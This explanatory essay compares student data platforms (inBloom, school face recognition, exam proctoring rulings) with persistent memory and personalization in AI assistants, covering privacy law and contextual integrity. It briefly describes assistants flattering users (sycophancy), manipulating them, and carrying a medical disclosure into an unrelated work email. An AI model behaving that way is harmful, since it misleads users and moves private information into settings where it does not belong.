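# What student data platform failures teach about memory and personalization in AI assistants

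## How student data platforms and assistant memory work

A student data platform is software that stores or combines student records for schools, universities or their suppliers. Schools have used such systems for decades to take attendance and report to governments, and more recently to predict which students will struggle. Several have failed publicly. Parents rejected one, courts and regulators stopped others, and some exposed data or made predictions of doubtful use.

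AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational programs built on large language models, and they now keep records of people too. ChatGPT gained persistent memory in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of how the feature developed. Persistent memory is information that an assistant's software keeps after a conversation ends and supplies to the model in later ones. It feeds a user profile, the stored or derived description of a person that a system uses for personalization. Personalization means changing the system's output according to what it has recorded or inferred about the user.

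A school's risk score for a pupil and an assistant's note that its user is vegetarian are both small parts of a profile, and the person described may not know about them. The failures of student data platforms are therefore some evidence about assistants, and that evidence is stronger the more alike the two kinds of system are.

### One pupil's record

The base layer of a school's software is the student information system, the official register of its pupils. PowerSchool, a large American vendor, says such a system includes academic, schedule, demographic, behaviour and health information. *Schools and Software* (2014) counts these systems among the "sources of truth" at the centre of everything else a school runs. A learning platform, where teachers set and mark work, sits on top of the register, and analytics software draws on both. Learning analytics means measuring and analysing data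 about learners to improve or predict their results. One of its products is the early warning system, a model that estimates each student's risk of dropping out or failing. Outside suppliers provide most of these layers, along with many smaller programs.

*School systems software maps* (2014) describes the software used by Alliance College-Ready Public Schools, a Los Angeles network with 22 schools and 10,000 students. PowerSchool held the register, Edmodo was the learning platform, DataDirector handled test data, and Schoolzilla did the reporting and analytics. The network also used Naviance for college counselling, MealTime for lunches, and teaching programs from Khan Academy, Achieve 3000 and others.

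Suppose an eleven-year-old girl had joined one of these schools. The office would have entered her name, birth date and any medical condition into PowerSchool. Edmodo would have needed her name and class, and would have added her assignments and messages. A reading program would have logged her answers. The lunch system would probably have needed a record of whether her family qualified for free meals, which depends on income. None of these suppliers needed all of this information, but the reporting layer existed to combine it. If the network had also run an early warning system, the model could have used her absences and marks to estimate the probability that she would drop out. That estimate is an inferred trait, meaning an attribute that a system derives from other evidence about a person, whether or not the person stated it.

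Schools also send records to district and state systems. A North Dakota Department of Public Instruction chart of the arrangement in place until July 2026 shows more than 480 school buildings feeding data into 168 district installations of PowerSchool. Student data and course codes then flow to a state reporting system, and another statewide database tracks students over the years. Each transfer makes another copy, so a mistake that the school office corrects can remain in other systems unless someone sends the correction along the same route.

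School districts have long tried to combine their student data. Education Week (2006) described companies that cleaned up data from a district's various databases, stored it on their own servers and sold tools for analysing it. Education Week (2014) reported that Forsyth County, Georgia, a district of 42,000 students, was connecting its learning platform to gradebooks, tests, online libraries and the messaging systems for students and parents. The motive was convenience, as teachers would have one place to take attendance, mark work and look up a pupil's progress.

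### From a conversation to a memory

An assistant almost never learns about its user by changing internally, as it did when it learned English. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) distinguishes three things that people call memory: the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers fixed by training; its context, which is the text it receives while producing a particular answer; and storage, where the application around the model keeps things for later. Chatting does not change the weights. Even within one conversation, the software typically sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, back to the model with each new one. Loomba and Leong cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares the model's condition without this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

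Persistent memory extends the same technique across conversations. If a user asking for a recipe mentions being vegetarian, the software saves that fact as a line of text. The timing varies by product. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models misuse memories, describes ChatGPT as extracting entries at each turn and Claude as doing so at the end of a session. Claude has since changed and now saves topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

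When the user comes back a week later, the software puts saved text in front of the new question. Pulipaka and colleagues write this down formally. Let Mᵤ = {m₁, …, mₙ} be the set of saved statements about user u, and let q be the new query. In the simplest design, which they report that many deployed systems use, the model receives the whole set joined to the query:

p = [Mᵤ ‖ q]

The model then samples the answer y from its output distribution given that prompt, y ~ f(· | p; θ), where θ are the weights. Only the memory has the subscript u. Two users who ask the same question get different answers because their prompts p differ, while the weights θ are the same for both.

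Sending every stored item becomes impractical once the store grows large, so many systems send only a selection. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software converts each stored item into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and converts the new query the same way. It then finds the few stored vectors closest to the query's and adds the corresponding text to the prompt. A request for dinner ideas can retrieve a note about a gluten allergy even though the two share no words.

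Models can now take in far more text at once, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that assistants still need a separate memory system, because a longer context provides no storage between sessions, no selective search through months of history, and no way to delete items or control access to them.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) catalogues research methods that do write memories into a model's weights, or into small add-on sets of weights. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) judges such methods less suitable for long-term personalization because their capacity is limited and updating them often means retraining. Separately, companies may use conversations to train later models, where their terms and the user's settings allow it. Training is harder to reverse than saving something to a memory feature. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026)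 points out that a person can look inside a memory feature and remove something, which nobody can readily do with a model's weights.

An assistant's memory is mostly stored text about an identifiable person, kept where someone could find, correct or delete it. In that respect it resembles the girl's file in PowerSchool more than it resembles anything in the model.

### Four sources of memory

AI assistants combine several mechanisms under the name "memory." The simplest is the saved entry, a short statement that the user asked the assistant to keep or that the software saved automatically. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes Claude's current memory as short files, arranged by topic, that the user can open and edit.

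To summarize chat history, a background process goes over many conversations and writes or rewrites a general description of the user. This description can include details the user never asked the assistant to remember. Claude's older design did this every 24 hours, and ChatGPT has had a version since 2025. When ChatGPT's version appeared, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the result a "dossier".

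Retrieval from past chats uses the old transcripts as the memory. Claude can search them when a user asks about a discussion from last month, and the search appears as a step in the conversation.

Connected accounts let an assistant use data from other services. Google's *Personal Intelligence* lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes how the assistant took a seven-digit number from a picture and worked out a van's trim level from old email. The connection is off until the user turns it on, but it can then draw on emails written years earlier that were never meant for an assistant.

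These differences determine what happens when a user deletes a conversation. Under Claude's older summary design, deleting a conversation also removed its contribution to the summary. Under the newer design, entries made from a conversation remain until the user deletes them separately. ChatGPT's saved memories work the same way, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A user who thinks there is one memory stored in one place will misunderstand what deletion does. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reviews studies that found ChatGPT users have an incomplete understanding of what the software stores.

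Any of these mechanisms can also preserve a mistake. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The software infers that the user is no longer allergic, saves that inference, and bases later recommendations on it. Some inferred traits are harder to spot. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It’s (Getting) Personal*, describe user modelling, in which a separate model compresses a person's behaviour into a long string of numbers. It can be hard even to tell which characteristics such a profile captures.

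### The law in outline

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) covers education records at American schools and colleges that receive federal education money. They generally need consent before disclosing identifiable information from those records. According to the law firm Troutman, that consent must come from the parent until the student turns 18 or enters higher education, and from the student after that.

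The rule has a large exception for "school officials", which can include companies. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* sets out four conditions. The outside party must perform a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees. The school must have direct control over how the party uses and maintains the records. The party may use the information only for the purpose of the disclosure and must follow the limits on sharing it further. The party must also meet the criteria for school officials in the school's yearly notice of FERPA rights.

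The school official exception requires "direct control", which EdSurge's *When Are Edtech Companies ‘School Officials’?* (2016) explains a school can establish by contract, without physical access to the vendor's servers. Some privacy advocates call the exception a loophole because it gives vendors access to student data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* quotes the official reasoning that vendors qualify because they are "acting for" the school, and that merely selling it something is not enough. That distinction depends on the contract, and AACRAO's *Ask the FERPA Professors*, an advice column from an association of university registrars, warns that many vendors ask institutions to accept standard online terms instead of negotiating an agreement.

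The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires commercial online services to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It covers services that are aimed at children under 13 or that know a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has accepted a school's consent in place of the parent's when the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. COPPA would have protected the eleven-year-old in Los Angeles until she turned 13, but her parents might never have received a consent form if her school consented in their place.

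Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both schools and AI assistants. An organisation needs one of six legal bases to process personal data: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interests that the person's own rights do not outweigh. Public authorities can't use legitimate interests for their official tasks. Consent is valid only if it is freely given, meaning that the person could refuse or withdraw it without detriment. According to the regulation's recitals, this is unlikely where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly when one is a public authority. Such an imbalance is a power asymmetry, in which one side can make the other worse off for refusing. It has been decisive in European rulings on school technology.

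The GDPR also defines profiling as any automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, preferences, reliability or behaviour. A dropout score easily fits this definition, and the wording also covers software that infers a user's tastes from old chats.

Article 5 then sets out principles that apply whichever legal basis an organisation relies on. Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. Under purpose limitation, an organisation may not reuse data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. Data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. The European Commission gives the example of a car-sharing company, which may need a customer's name, address and card number, and perhaps to know about a disability, but does not need the customer's racial origin. The remaining principles require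 organisations to keep data accurate, delete it when they no longer need it, keep it secure, and be able to show that they have done all this.

Data minimisation is easy to apply to car-sharing because the purpose is narrow, but it is harder to apply to an assistant that offers help with anything, since almost any fact might someday be useful.

### Contextual integrity

This is one reason writers on assistant memory often use a different test. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Helen Nissenbaum proposed that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. Her later *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) gives the full version, in which describing a flow requires specifying five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition under which it moves,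 called the transmission principle.

Suppose a mother tells the school nurse that her daughter has epilepsy. The daughter is the subject, the mother the sender and the nurse the recipient. The information is medical, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. If the same fact reaches a supplier of college-counselling software, only the recipient has changed, but most people would object. Consent is only one possible transmission principle, so a signed consent form doesn't settle whether a flow of information is proper. The theory also doesn't treat less data as more privacy, since the nurse ought to know about the epilepsy.

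Contextual integrity overlaps with purpose limitation, but the two tests can give different results. KC and colleagues describe a user who mentions a medical condition while asking for health advice. The assistant later uses that information when drafting an email to a coworker. The company may have collected the information lawfully, and the user may have switched memory on. If the company's stated purpose was to personalize its answers, both uses arguably fall within it. Under contextual integrity, the second use is still a breach, because the information has moved from a medical setting to a professional one. Retrieval makes such moves likely because it selects information by closeness of meaning, which doesn't ensure that the information suits the setting. KC and colleagues conclude that systems should store each piece of information with the limits on its use, and enforce those limits.

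Inference is harder for the theory to handle. Nissenbaum recalls the American practice in the 1980s of matching a database of welfare recipients against one of federal employees to find fraud. Each database followed its own rules, and only the match raised suspicion. For her, the crucial question is whether the norms for the original data are enough to govern what someone derives from it. That question applies to both a student's dropout score and a guess about a chatbot user's health.

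Nissenbaum favours established norms by default, but allows a new practice to displace them if it better serves people's interests, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. She grants that critics may find this naive, since norms can become established because they suit the powerful. Schools can at least start from old expectations about nurses, teachers and report cards, but people have had only a few years to form any about a program they use as tutor, secretary and confidant in the same window.

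Three more terms describe what can go wrong once a profile exists. Leakage is the share of a person's attributes that someone can correctly infer from a stored record. (Pulipaka and colleagues use "cross-domain leakage" for a different problem, in which a memory from one area of life improperly affects an answer about another.) Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Manipulation is influencing a person by exploiting their weaknesses or hiding the influence, rather than by giving reasons.

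### Differences between schools and assistants

Children have to attend school, so a family that objects to a platform may have no way to avoid it short of changing schools, and a pupil who refuses to log in may not be able to hand in homework. An adult who dislikes an assistant's memory can turn it off or stop using the product. This is the largest difference between the two settings, and it means the school rulings on consent apply less directly to assistants. But an imbalance can remain even when use is voluntary. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (2025) concerns an advantage that arises when AI systems keep detailed histories of the people they deal with, and argues for protecting "mutual forgetting".

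Schools also choose the product. Students, whose data the software holds, don't buy it and usually can't access its settings. Assistant users mostly choose their own assistant, and can often read and edit at least part of what it has saved about them. But a school district can negotiate a contract, forbid reuse of the data and demand its deletion, and is expected under FERPA to keep control of it. An individual assistant user accepts the standard terms. Assistant users can therefore leave more easily than students can, but they have less say over the terms than a district does.

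School records are mostly structured, with separate fields for information such as attendance and allergies, and a school can restrict access to a single field. Sampson and Bogen observe that it is relatively simple to define when a system may use each category of structured data, whereas with free text developers must first build something that detects the sensitive parts. Claude by default does not store information about health, religion, politics and similar subjects, so its software must recognise them however a user words them. The contrast isn't perfect, because learning platforms also hold essays and messages.

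Free text also includes information about other people. Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers, and those people did not choose to talk to Claude.

The settings have begun to overlap. Dartmouth's *What is Memory and how do I use it?* describes the university's own assistant, whose memory feature is off unless the student turns it on. Google offers Personal Intelligence only to adults with personal accounts, so an eligible nineteen-year-old student can use it in a personal Gmail account but not in the one the university provides.

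## inBloom: the shared pupil database that parents rejected

The reporting software at Alliance's schools in Los Angeles combined the records of about 10,000 students. inBloom tried to do the same for whole states. It was both a data platform and the nonprofit organisation that ran it. Two charities, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, provided $100 million for it. By January 2013, nine states with more than 11 million students between them had joined. inBloom launched publicly that February and announced in April 2014 that it was closing.

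*The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017) is the fullest account of what happened. It draws on interviews with 18 people, which the three researchers carried out for Data & Society, a New York research institute, between October 2015 and December 2016. Most of those interviewed had worked for inBloom, its main funder, its suppliers or the school systems that were supposed to use it. Only one, Leonie Haimson of the campaign group Class Size Matters, had led the opposition, and the list includes no classroom teachers. The study is therefore stronger on how inBloom's builders and buyers understood its failure than on what parents thought. Data & Society received money from Microsoft and had earlier received some from the Gates Foundation, though it states that no funder had a role in the study. McCormick had worked for a firm with a $31 million contract on one of New York's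 inBloom-linked projects.

### One store for many districts

inBloom's founders started from a real nuisance. Schools kept student data in many incompatible programs, so a company with a new reading app had to connect it separately to each district's systems. If 20 apps need data from 100 districts, that could mean 2,000 connections. With one shared format, each app and each district needs only one, or 120 in all.

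Districts would copy records from their registers and test databases into a central cloud store, in a standard format. Outside developers could write lesson software or teachers' dashboards that requested records through a common interface. inBloom told the education blogger Audrey Watters that no third party would get access unless a district or state authorised it. Its representatives quoted prices of $2 to $5 per student.

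inBloom's purpose was personalized learning. At a conference in Texas in March 2013, Bill Gates compared this kind of learning to Yoda teaching Luke Skywalker, reviewing the material when Luke was confused and finding a relevant example when he was bored.

Districts could have shared a data format without storing their data in one place, and some wanted to do that. James Peterson, the technology chief for schools in Bloomington, Illinois, recalled asking inBloom to let districts run the software on their own servers. inBloom replied that it was not going to have 50 copies around the country. Peterson's side thought it would probably not have even one. According to Bulger and colleagues, the central design was attractive because researchers could compare students across district and state lines, and because a system built at full scale might persuade software companies to support it. Neither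 benefit mattered much to a district used to controlling its own data. The companies that sold student information systems were also reluctant, because inBloom would come between them and the records they managed.

### How the states left

The 11 million figure is the number of students in the participating states. The database never held that many records, because many states had joined through one or a few pilot districts and some never committed to uploading anything.

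Louisiana left first, in April 2013, after parents protested and conflicting reports circulated about whether districts were sending Social Security numbers through inBloom. In May, Georgia's school superintendent promised parents that the state would not share student data with inBloom, and Reuters reported that Delaware and Kentucky had no plans to do so either. Guilford County, the only pilot district in North Carolina, withdrew on 1 August without giving reasons. Jefferson County in Colorado, once among the most enthusiastic, withdrew in November, when a newly elected majority on its school board opposed the project. That left three of the nine, including Massachusetts, which was still evaluating inBloom, and Illinois, which had begun building its own federated system, in which separate organisations keep their own data and share it as needed.

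New York was different because the state had built several projects around inBloom's database. It had also required districts to take part to be eligible for money from Race to the Top, a federal programme that offered states $4.35 billion for school reform, including new data systems. About 40 districts asked to leave by the end of 2013, even though leaving meant giving up grant money.

Fifty Democrats in the state assembly asked the education commissioner to withhold student data from inBloom, and the main New York City teachers' union called for an end to the contract. Twelve parents sued, but a judge dismissed their case in early February 2014. Weeks later, the legislature passed a budget that barred the state from sharing identifiable student data with any provider of this kind of shared database. inBloom had lost its largest partner, and it announced its closure the next month.

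### Poor communication or a poor case

Many insiders thought inBloom was a good idea that its makers explained badly. Sharren Bates, its chief product officer, told Bulger and colleagues that it had "an advocacy and perception problem" rather than a real problem with privacy or parents. Jeff Alderson, the technical architect of New York's implementation, said that inBloom's representatives kept giving technical answers to emotional questions. About 150 people came to a public meeting that Haimson organised in New York in April 2013, but nobody from inBloom or the Gates Foundation attended. The timing was also bad. That summer Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance, and late in the year the retailer Target announced a data breach that affected tens of millions of customers.

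Bulger and colleagues mostly share this view. They conclude that the public had a low tolerance for risk and treated possible harms as certain. Some of their interviewees compared the campaign to the movement against vaccines.

Haimson objected to that comparison. She replied that the opposition looks irrational only to someone who has already assumed that inBloom was revolutionary, secure and transparent (Herold, 2017, *New Autopsy of inBloom Re-ignites Old Debates About Sharing Student Data*). Before any large-scale sharing began, she and other opponents wanted evidence that pooling data improved learning. Bulger answered that not understanding something is no reason to forbid it, and that it was fair to check whether the fears were accurate.

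Some of the parents' fears were unfounded, or at least nobody has produced evidence for them. Parents in Jefferson County were convinced that the district was selling their children's data, according to its superintendent, Cynthia Stevenson. But the invitation to Haimson's meeting warned that inBloom would disclose test scores, disciplinary records and health information to for-profit companies that were developing "learning products". That was close to the intended design, although the types of data varied by place. As a safeguard, a district or state had to approve the disclosure, but this would not have reassured parents who distrusted the district or state.

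There was little evidence that inBloom would help children. Its predecessor's web page on personalized learning cited a single study, by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, which found that students learned more in small tutoring groups than in classes of 30. That finding about tutoring is weak evidence for the benefits of a database. New York City had already spent more than $80 million on an earlier data system, ARIS, and some of ARIS's developers later worked on inBloom. In 2012 the city's comptroller, its chief auditor, found that the education department couldn't effectively measure whether ARIS improved students' performance, and that many teachers and principals used other systems instead.

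Tom Dunn, the communications director of New York's education department, remembered asking in meetings what inBloom did because he needed examples for teachers and parents, but he didn't get enough of them. His account supports Haimson's complaint as much as the insiders' complaint about communication, because a state official whose job was to promote the system couldn't find out what it would do in a classroom.

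Jefferson County's experience also counts against the theory that better communication would have saved inBloom. The district made explanatory videos, involved teachers early and had union officers speak for the project. Other districts admired the result, but Jefferson County still left inBloom. A tax dispute and a bitter local election contributed to its departure, so the case doesn't prove that communication was useless. By contrast, Olga Garcia-Kaplan, a New York parent who worked in data science, came to support inBloom because it would have let her see her own children's school records, though she said it took effort to get her questions answered.

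Some people close to the project doubted that inBloom would have survived even without the parents' opposition. Michael Horn, a member of its board, argued in Education Next's *inBloom’s Collapse Offers Lessons For Innovation In Education* that it had high costs and needed many customers quickly, but its market was a small number of slow-moving districts. Data & Society's *inBloom’s collapse undermined personalized learning and data standards efforts*, an essay published alongside the study, is harsher about inBloom than the study. It says local distrust of companies that come to "fix" education is often justified, and criticises inBloom for making agreements with government officials without winning over communities.

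### Security, law and acceptance

Horn also thought inBloom would have protected privacy far better than the makeshift arrangements in most school systems. Rob Curtin, a Microsoft executive at the time, told Bulger and colleagues much the same. Neither gave measurements, but the claim is plausible because a well-funded organisation can employ security specialists that a small district can't.

A pooled store can be more secure and still expose more records in a single breach. Suppose 100 districts each hold s records and each has a probability p of a breach in a given year. The expected number of exposed records is 100ps. If the districts put everything in one store with a breach probability q, the expected number is 100qs, which is lower whenever q is smaller than p. But one breach can now expose 100s records instead of s. A larger store is also a more attractive target, which may raise q.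 Parents who cared most about the worst case had a reason to object even if Horn was right about the average.

Security addressed only part of the objection, because the campaigners were also worried about companies that would have permission to access the data.

inBloom's representatives answered that worry with the law. They told parents that the platform complied with FERPA, whose school official exception lets schools share data with contractors without asking parents. According to Bulger and colleagues, these brief and legalistic assurances only hardened opponents' views. Bates was surprised to find that many opponents did not know how much student data districts already managed. For her, this showed that inBloom was doing nothing unusual. A parent could reasonably have taken it as news about the schools.

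Complying with the law clearly wasn't enough to win over New York's parents, and it didn't keep inBloom legal, because the legislature changed the law. But the case is weaker evidence that people will reject pooled data in general. Opposition to inBloom was mixed up with anger about standardised tests, the Common Core curriculum standards and the involvement of Rupert Murdoch's News Corp, which owned the company that had helped build the platform. Schools also kept giving student records to other private suppliers under the same federal rules, with much less protest. Mary Fox Alter, a New York superintendent who was critical of inBloom, said her district used Microsoft Office 365 because Microsoft had promised not to market to children or share their data, and had said how long it would keep the data. Unlike a statement that a company complies with FERPA, those are limits that a parent can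 understand and check against later conduct.

### After the closure

By early 2017 state legislators had introduced more than 400 bills on student data privacy. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act of 2014 bars companies from selling pupils' data or using it for targeted advertising. New York began requiring a data privacy officer. By January 2017, 323 companies had signed a Student Data Privacy Pledge, although the journalist Natasha Singer pointed out that it had no enforcement mandate.

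Schools kept using student data. Bulger and colleagues found that they turned to closed, proprietary products and adopted them piecemeal. inBloom's supporters consider this perverse, because its open-source software and public plans made it easier to attack than a company that developed its product in private. Their claim that the replacements are less secure is hard to test, though PowerSchool, one of the biggest, later had a large breach. Schools were already using closed systems before inBloom existed, but the campaign removed an open alternative to them. The main gain for parents was that no single store held all the data.

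### Google's Personal Intelligence

Google's Personal Intelligence combines data about one person much as inBloom would have combined data about a pupil. It launched in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that it would be off by default. At first, only paying subscribers in the United States could use it in Gemini. They could connect Photos, Search services, YouTube history and Google Workspace (including Gmail, Calendar and Drive).

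Google has expanded it several times since. In March, Google opened the feature to more people in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, and to free users of the Gemini app and of Gemini in the Chrome browser, all in the United States, according to *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (Google, 2026). *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation* (Washenko, 2026) reports that image creation followed in June, and *Google is making Gemini smarter behind the wheel* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes the feature's arrival in cars in October. On 23 November, Google announced that AI Mode users could also connect Drive, the Gemini app and Google Wallet, which stores payment cards and passes, according to *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours* (Stein, 2026).

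Gemini can now connect to six groups of data, because Google has added Contacts and Wallet to the original four. This increases the number of possible pairs from six to fifteen. Not every pair produces something useful or harmful, but the software can use any pair to infer something that neither source contains.

Pooling data lets an assistant draw those conclusions. In one of Google's examples, a traveller wants to eat during a layover, and Gemini can combine the foods the traveller likes with the arrival gate, the departure gate, the walk between them and the boarding time. In another, a person has a broken device and has forgotten which model it is, and Gemini can find the model from the receipt. No single app could do the first, and the second would take a person some searching.

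The same process produces much more intimate information. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* explains that, depending on the user's settings, Gemini can use Photos to infer the user's interests, their relationships with the people pictured, and where they have been. It does this partly by associating the user's face with locations and times. Google also warns that connected data may concern race, religion or health, and that Gemini will have access to whatever the user adds to these apps later.

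In terms of contextual integrity, this merges settings that people ordinarily keep apart. An inbox can hold a clinic's appointment reminder, a message from a lawyer and a school's letter about a child. Wallet can add payments and linked financial accounts, and search history can include questions the user has asked nobody else. Each piece of information came with its own expectations, and a request for weekend plans could draw on any of them. Google says that Gemini uses the connected data only when it determines that doing so would be helpful, but helpful information can still be inappropriate to use. Researchers have begun to measure how often models use information in settings where it doesn't belong.

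Fortune raised a security concern similar to the one about inBloom, that someone who broke into a Google account could reach information gathered from several services. The comparison is weaker here because inBloom would have made new copies of records held by many separate districts, while Google already stored the emails, photos and searches, usually behind the same password. An intruder could have read them before Personal Intelligence existed. An assistant that can search and summarize them would save the intruder time, and Gemini's saved activity may hold further copies, but the main change is in what the software can infer.

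### Enrolment and opting in

Personal Intelligence handles consent much better than New York did with inBloom. A state or district decided whether to send pupils' records to inBloom, and a parent who objected had to persuade a school board, a legislature or a court. Adults decide for themselves whether to use Personal Intelligence, and can refuse without losing a school grant or access to Gmail.

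Google shows eligible users a card where they can connect all, some or none of the available apps to Gemini, but connecting Workspace brings in the entire inbox, including old messages. Personalization is then on in every new chat unless the user turns it off for that chat. To make Gemini forget a fact from a connected app, the user must both delete the chats that contain it and disconnect the app, because the fact can still be available through either one.

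A user's choice to share data can also remain in effect after the terms they agreed to have changed. Google used to promise that it did not base personalized ads on content from Gmail, Drive or Photos. The privacy policy that took effect on 16 October 2026 makes an exception for people who make this data available to other Google services that carry personalized ads, for example through Personal Intelligence. The anoni.net community (2026), in *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy*, found that a single connection gives all of Google's Search services, including Maps, Shopping and Flights, access to the data. Google says that connecting apps is entirely opt-in and that it will not base ads directly on the inbox or photo library, but it states on its help page that it may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from them. A person who connected Gmail to AI Mode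 in March, perhaps to get restaurant suggestions, did so under the old promise. That person can disconnect Gmail, but Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, warns that information already in the Search history may remain.

State enrolment unintentionally helped opponents by making everyone's data depend on the same decision. They could hold a meeting, make the decision an election issue and end enrolment across New York with a clause in a budget. Users of Personal Intelligence each decide separately, so one who dislikes the new advertising terms can usually only change their own settings. The anoni.net community found no public response from advocacy groups or data protection authorities by 1 November. Two weeks is a short time, and a small community site could have missed a response, but inBloom's opponents were organising before it launched.

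Individual consent also leaves out the other people in the data. Google says the insights Gemini creates cover a user's relationships and the people in their world, and the connected data can include contacts' phone numbers, addresses and birthdays. A woman who emails her brother about her divorce has no say in whether he connects his inbox to Gemini, and she will probably never know if he does.

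## Consent in schools: rulings from Sweden, Italy and the United States

New York signed pupils up for inBloom without asking their families. An upper secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, got families' consent before it tested face recognition on a class, but in 2019 the Swedish data protection authority ruled that the consent was invalid. Italian regulators later reached the same conclusion about consent to exam software. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has kept consent as the basis for collecting children's data but has restricted how companies may obtain it and what it covers.

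### Attendance by camera in Skellefteå

*Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), a decision by Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen, describes a school's three-week trial of face recognition for taking attendance with 22 pupils. A camera filmed the pupils as they entered the classroom, and software compared the footage with pictures the school had registered. The school board estimated that taking attendance used up ten minutes of every lesson, and that face recognition would save 17,280 hours a year at the school. The school kept the data on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked cabinet. Guardians gave explicit consent. Pupils who didn't want to take part could have their attendance recorded the old way, and those who agreed could withdraw at any time.

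The authority held that whether consent is voluntary depends on the relationship between the parties as well as on the choice offered. Pupils depend on their school for marks, student finance and education, and so for their chances of later work or study. The authority did not rule out consent by pupils and parents in every case, and it cited a government inquiry's view that consent could be suitable for school photographs. Attendance was different because the law requires schools to check it and the record matters a good deal to the pupil.

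The board also argued that it was carrying out a public task. The authority agreed that this covers ordinary attendance records, but face recognition uses biometric data (body measurements that identify a person), and no Swedish law expressly allowed schools to use such data for attendance. Face recognition also breached data minimisation, because teachers can take attendance in less intrusive ways. The board had assessed the risks itself and concluded that it did not need a special risk assessment.

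The authority fined the board 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), when the maximum was 10 million kronor, and warned it against continuing. A Stockholm appeal court rejected the school's appeal in June 2021 and agreed that the consent was not voluntary, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

The decision contains no evidence that any family felt pressured. The authority inferred the pressure from the families' relationship with the school, and some families may have liked the idea. The finding on data minimisation is stronger, because it would hold even if all 22 families had been enthusiastic. Access Now's *In the EU, facial recognition in schools gets an F in data protection* notes that the French authority also rejected consent as the legal basis for a school face recognition project, and that neither regulator settled whether another legal basis could support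 one.

### Exam monitoring in Milan

During the pandemic, Bocconi, a private university in Milan, held exams remotely with software from the American company Respondus. LockDown Browser kept students from opening other programs, and Respondus Monitor recorded them, took snapshots at random moments and analysed their behaviour automatically, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker and Reclaim Your Face's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams*. A student complained, and in September 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Bocconi €200,000. The authority's reasons included the lack of a legal basis for using biometric data and the failure to inform students properly, according to EDRi's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021).

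Bocconi had relied on its students' consent. The authority rejected that because of the imbalance between a university and the people it examines, even though Bocconi was private. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026), a later decision by the same authority, explains why private status made no difference. Private and public universities pursue the same public interest when they teach and award degrees, so both must look for a legal basis in the laws that govern that work.

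*From data subjects to data suspects*, a comparison of European decisions on exam monitoring, gives the rest of the reasoning in the Bocconi case. The software turned video of each student's face into a biometric template, which no Italian law authorised for exams. Flagging unusual behaviour amounted to profiling and put students at risk, because a flag could lead to a cancelled exam. The software also collected more information about behaviour than a valid exam required. Bocconi had planned to keep the data for five years but cut this to one year during the proceedings.

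A teacher made the final decision about each student the software flagged. Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, held in *Ordinanza n. 12967 del 13/05/2024* (2024) that a final human check does not affect whether a system processes biometric data. Constructor, a company that sells exam monitoring, reports in *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* (2026) that the court proceedings eventually reduced the fine to €150,000. Bocconi University (2025) now uses its public task as the legal basis for its exams and rules out profiling. Students who take a written exam on their own laptops in the classroom still use LockDown Browser, but staff check their identity cards.

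The 2026 decision concerned eCampus, an online university with almost 50,000 students. It used face recognition to confirm that people on a teacher-training course were attending its online classes, which had 400 to 500 participants each. eCampus told students in its privacy notice that they could not attend without consenting. It argued that consent was still free because students could take the course in person at another institution. The authority rejected this argument and fined eCampus €50,000. It relied on European guidelines under which a company can't point to a competitor's equivalent service to show that consent is free. Otherwise, whether consent was free would depend on what other companies offered and whether the person found the alternative truly equivalent. The guidelines apply to commercial services as well as universities, so this is the part of the Italian decisions most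 useful for thinking about assistants.

Rejecting consent as a legal basis doesn't necessarily protect students. Dutch judges allowed a university to use automated exam monitoring because the university was performing a public task and so didn't need the students' consent. The students lost largely because they failed to identify a less intrusive method that would have worked as well. In Italy, the university lost because the law limited the use of biometric data and profiling, and those limits were enforced.

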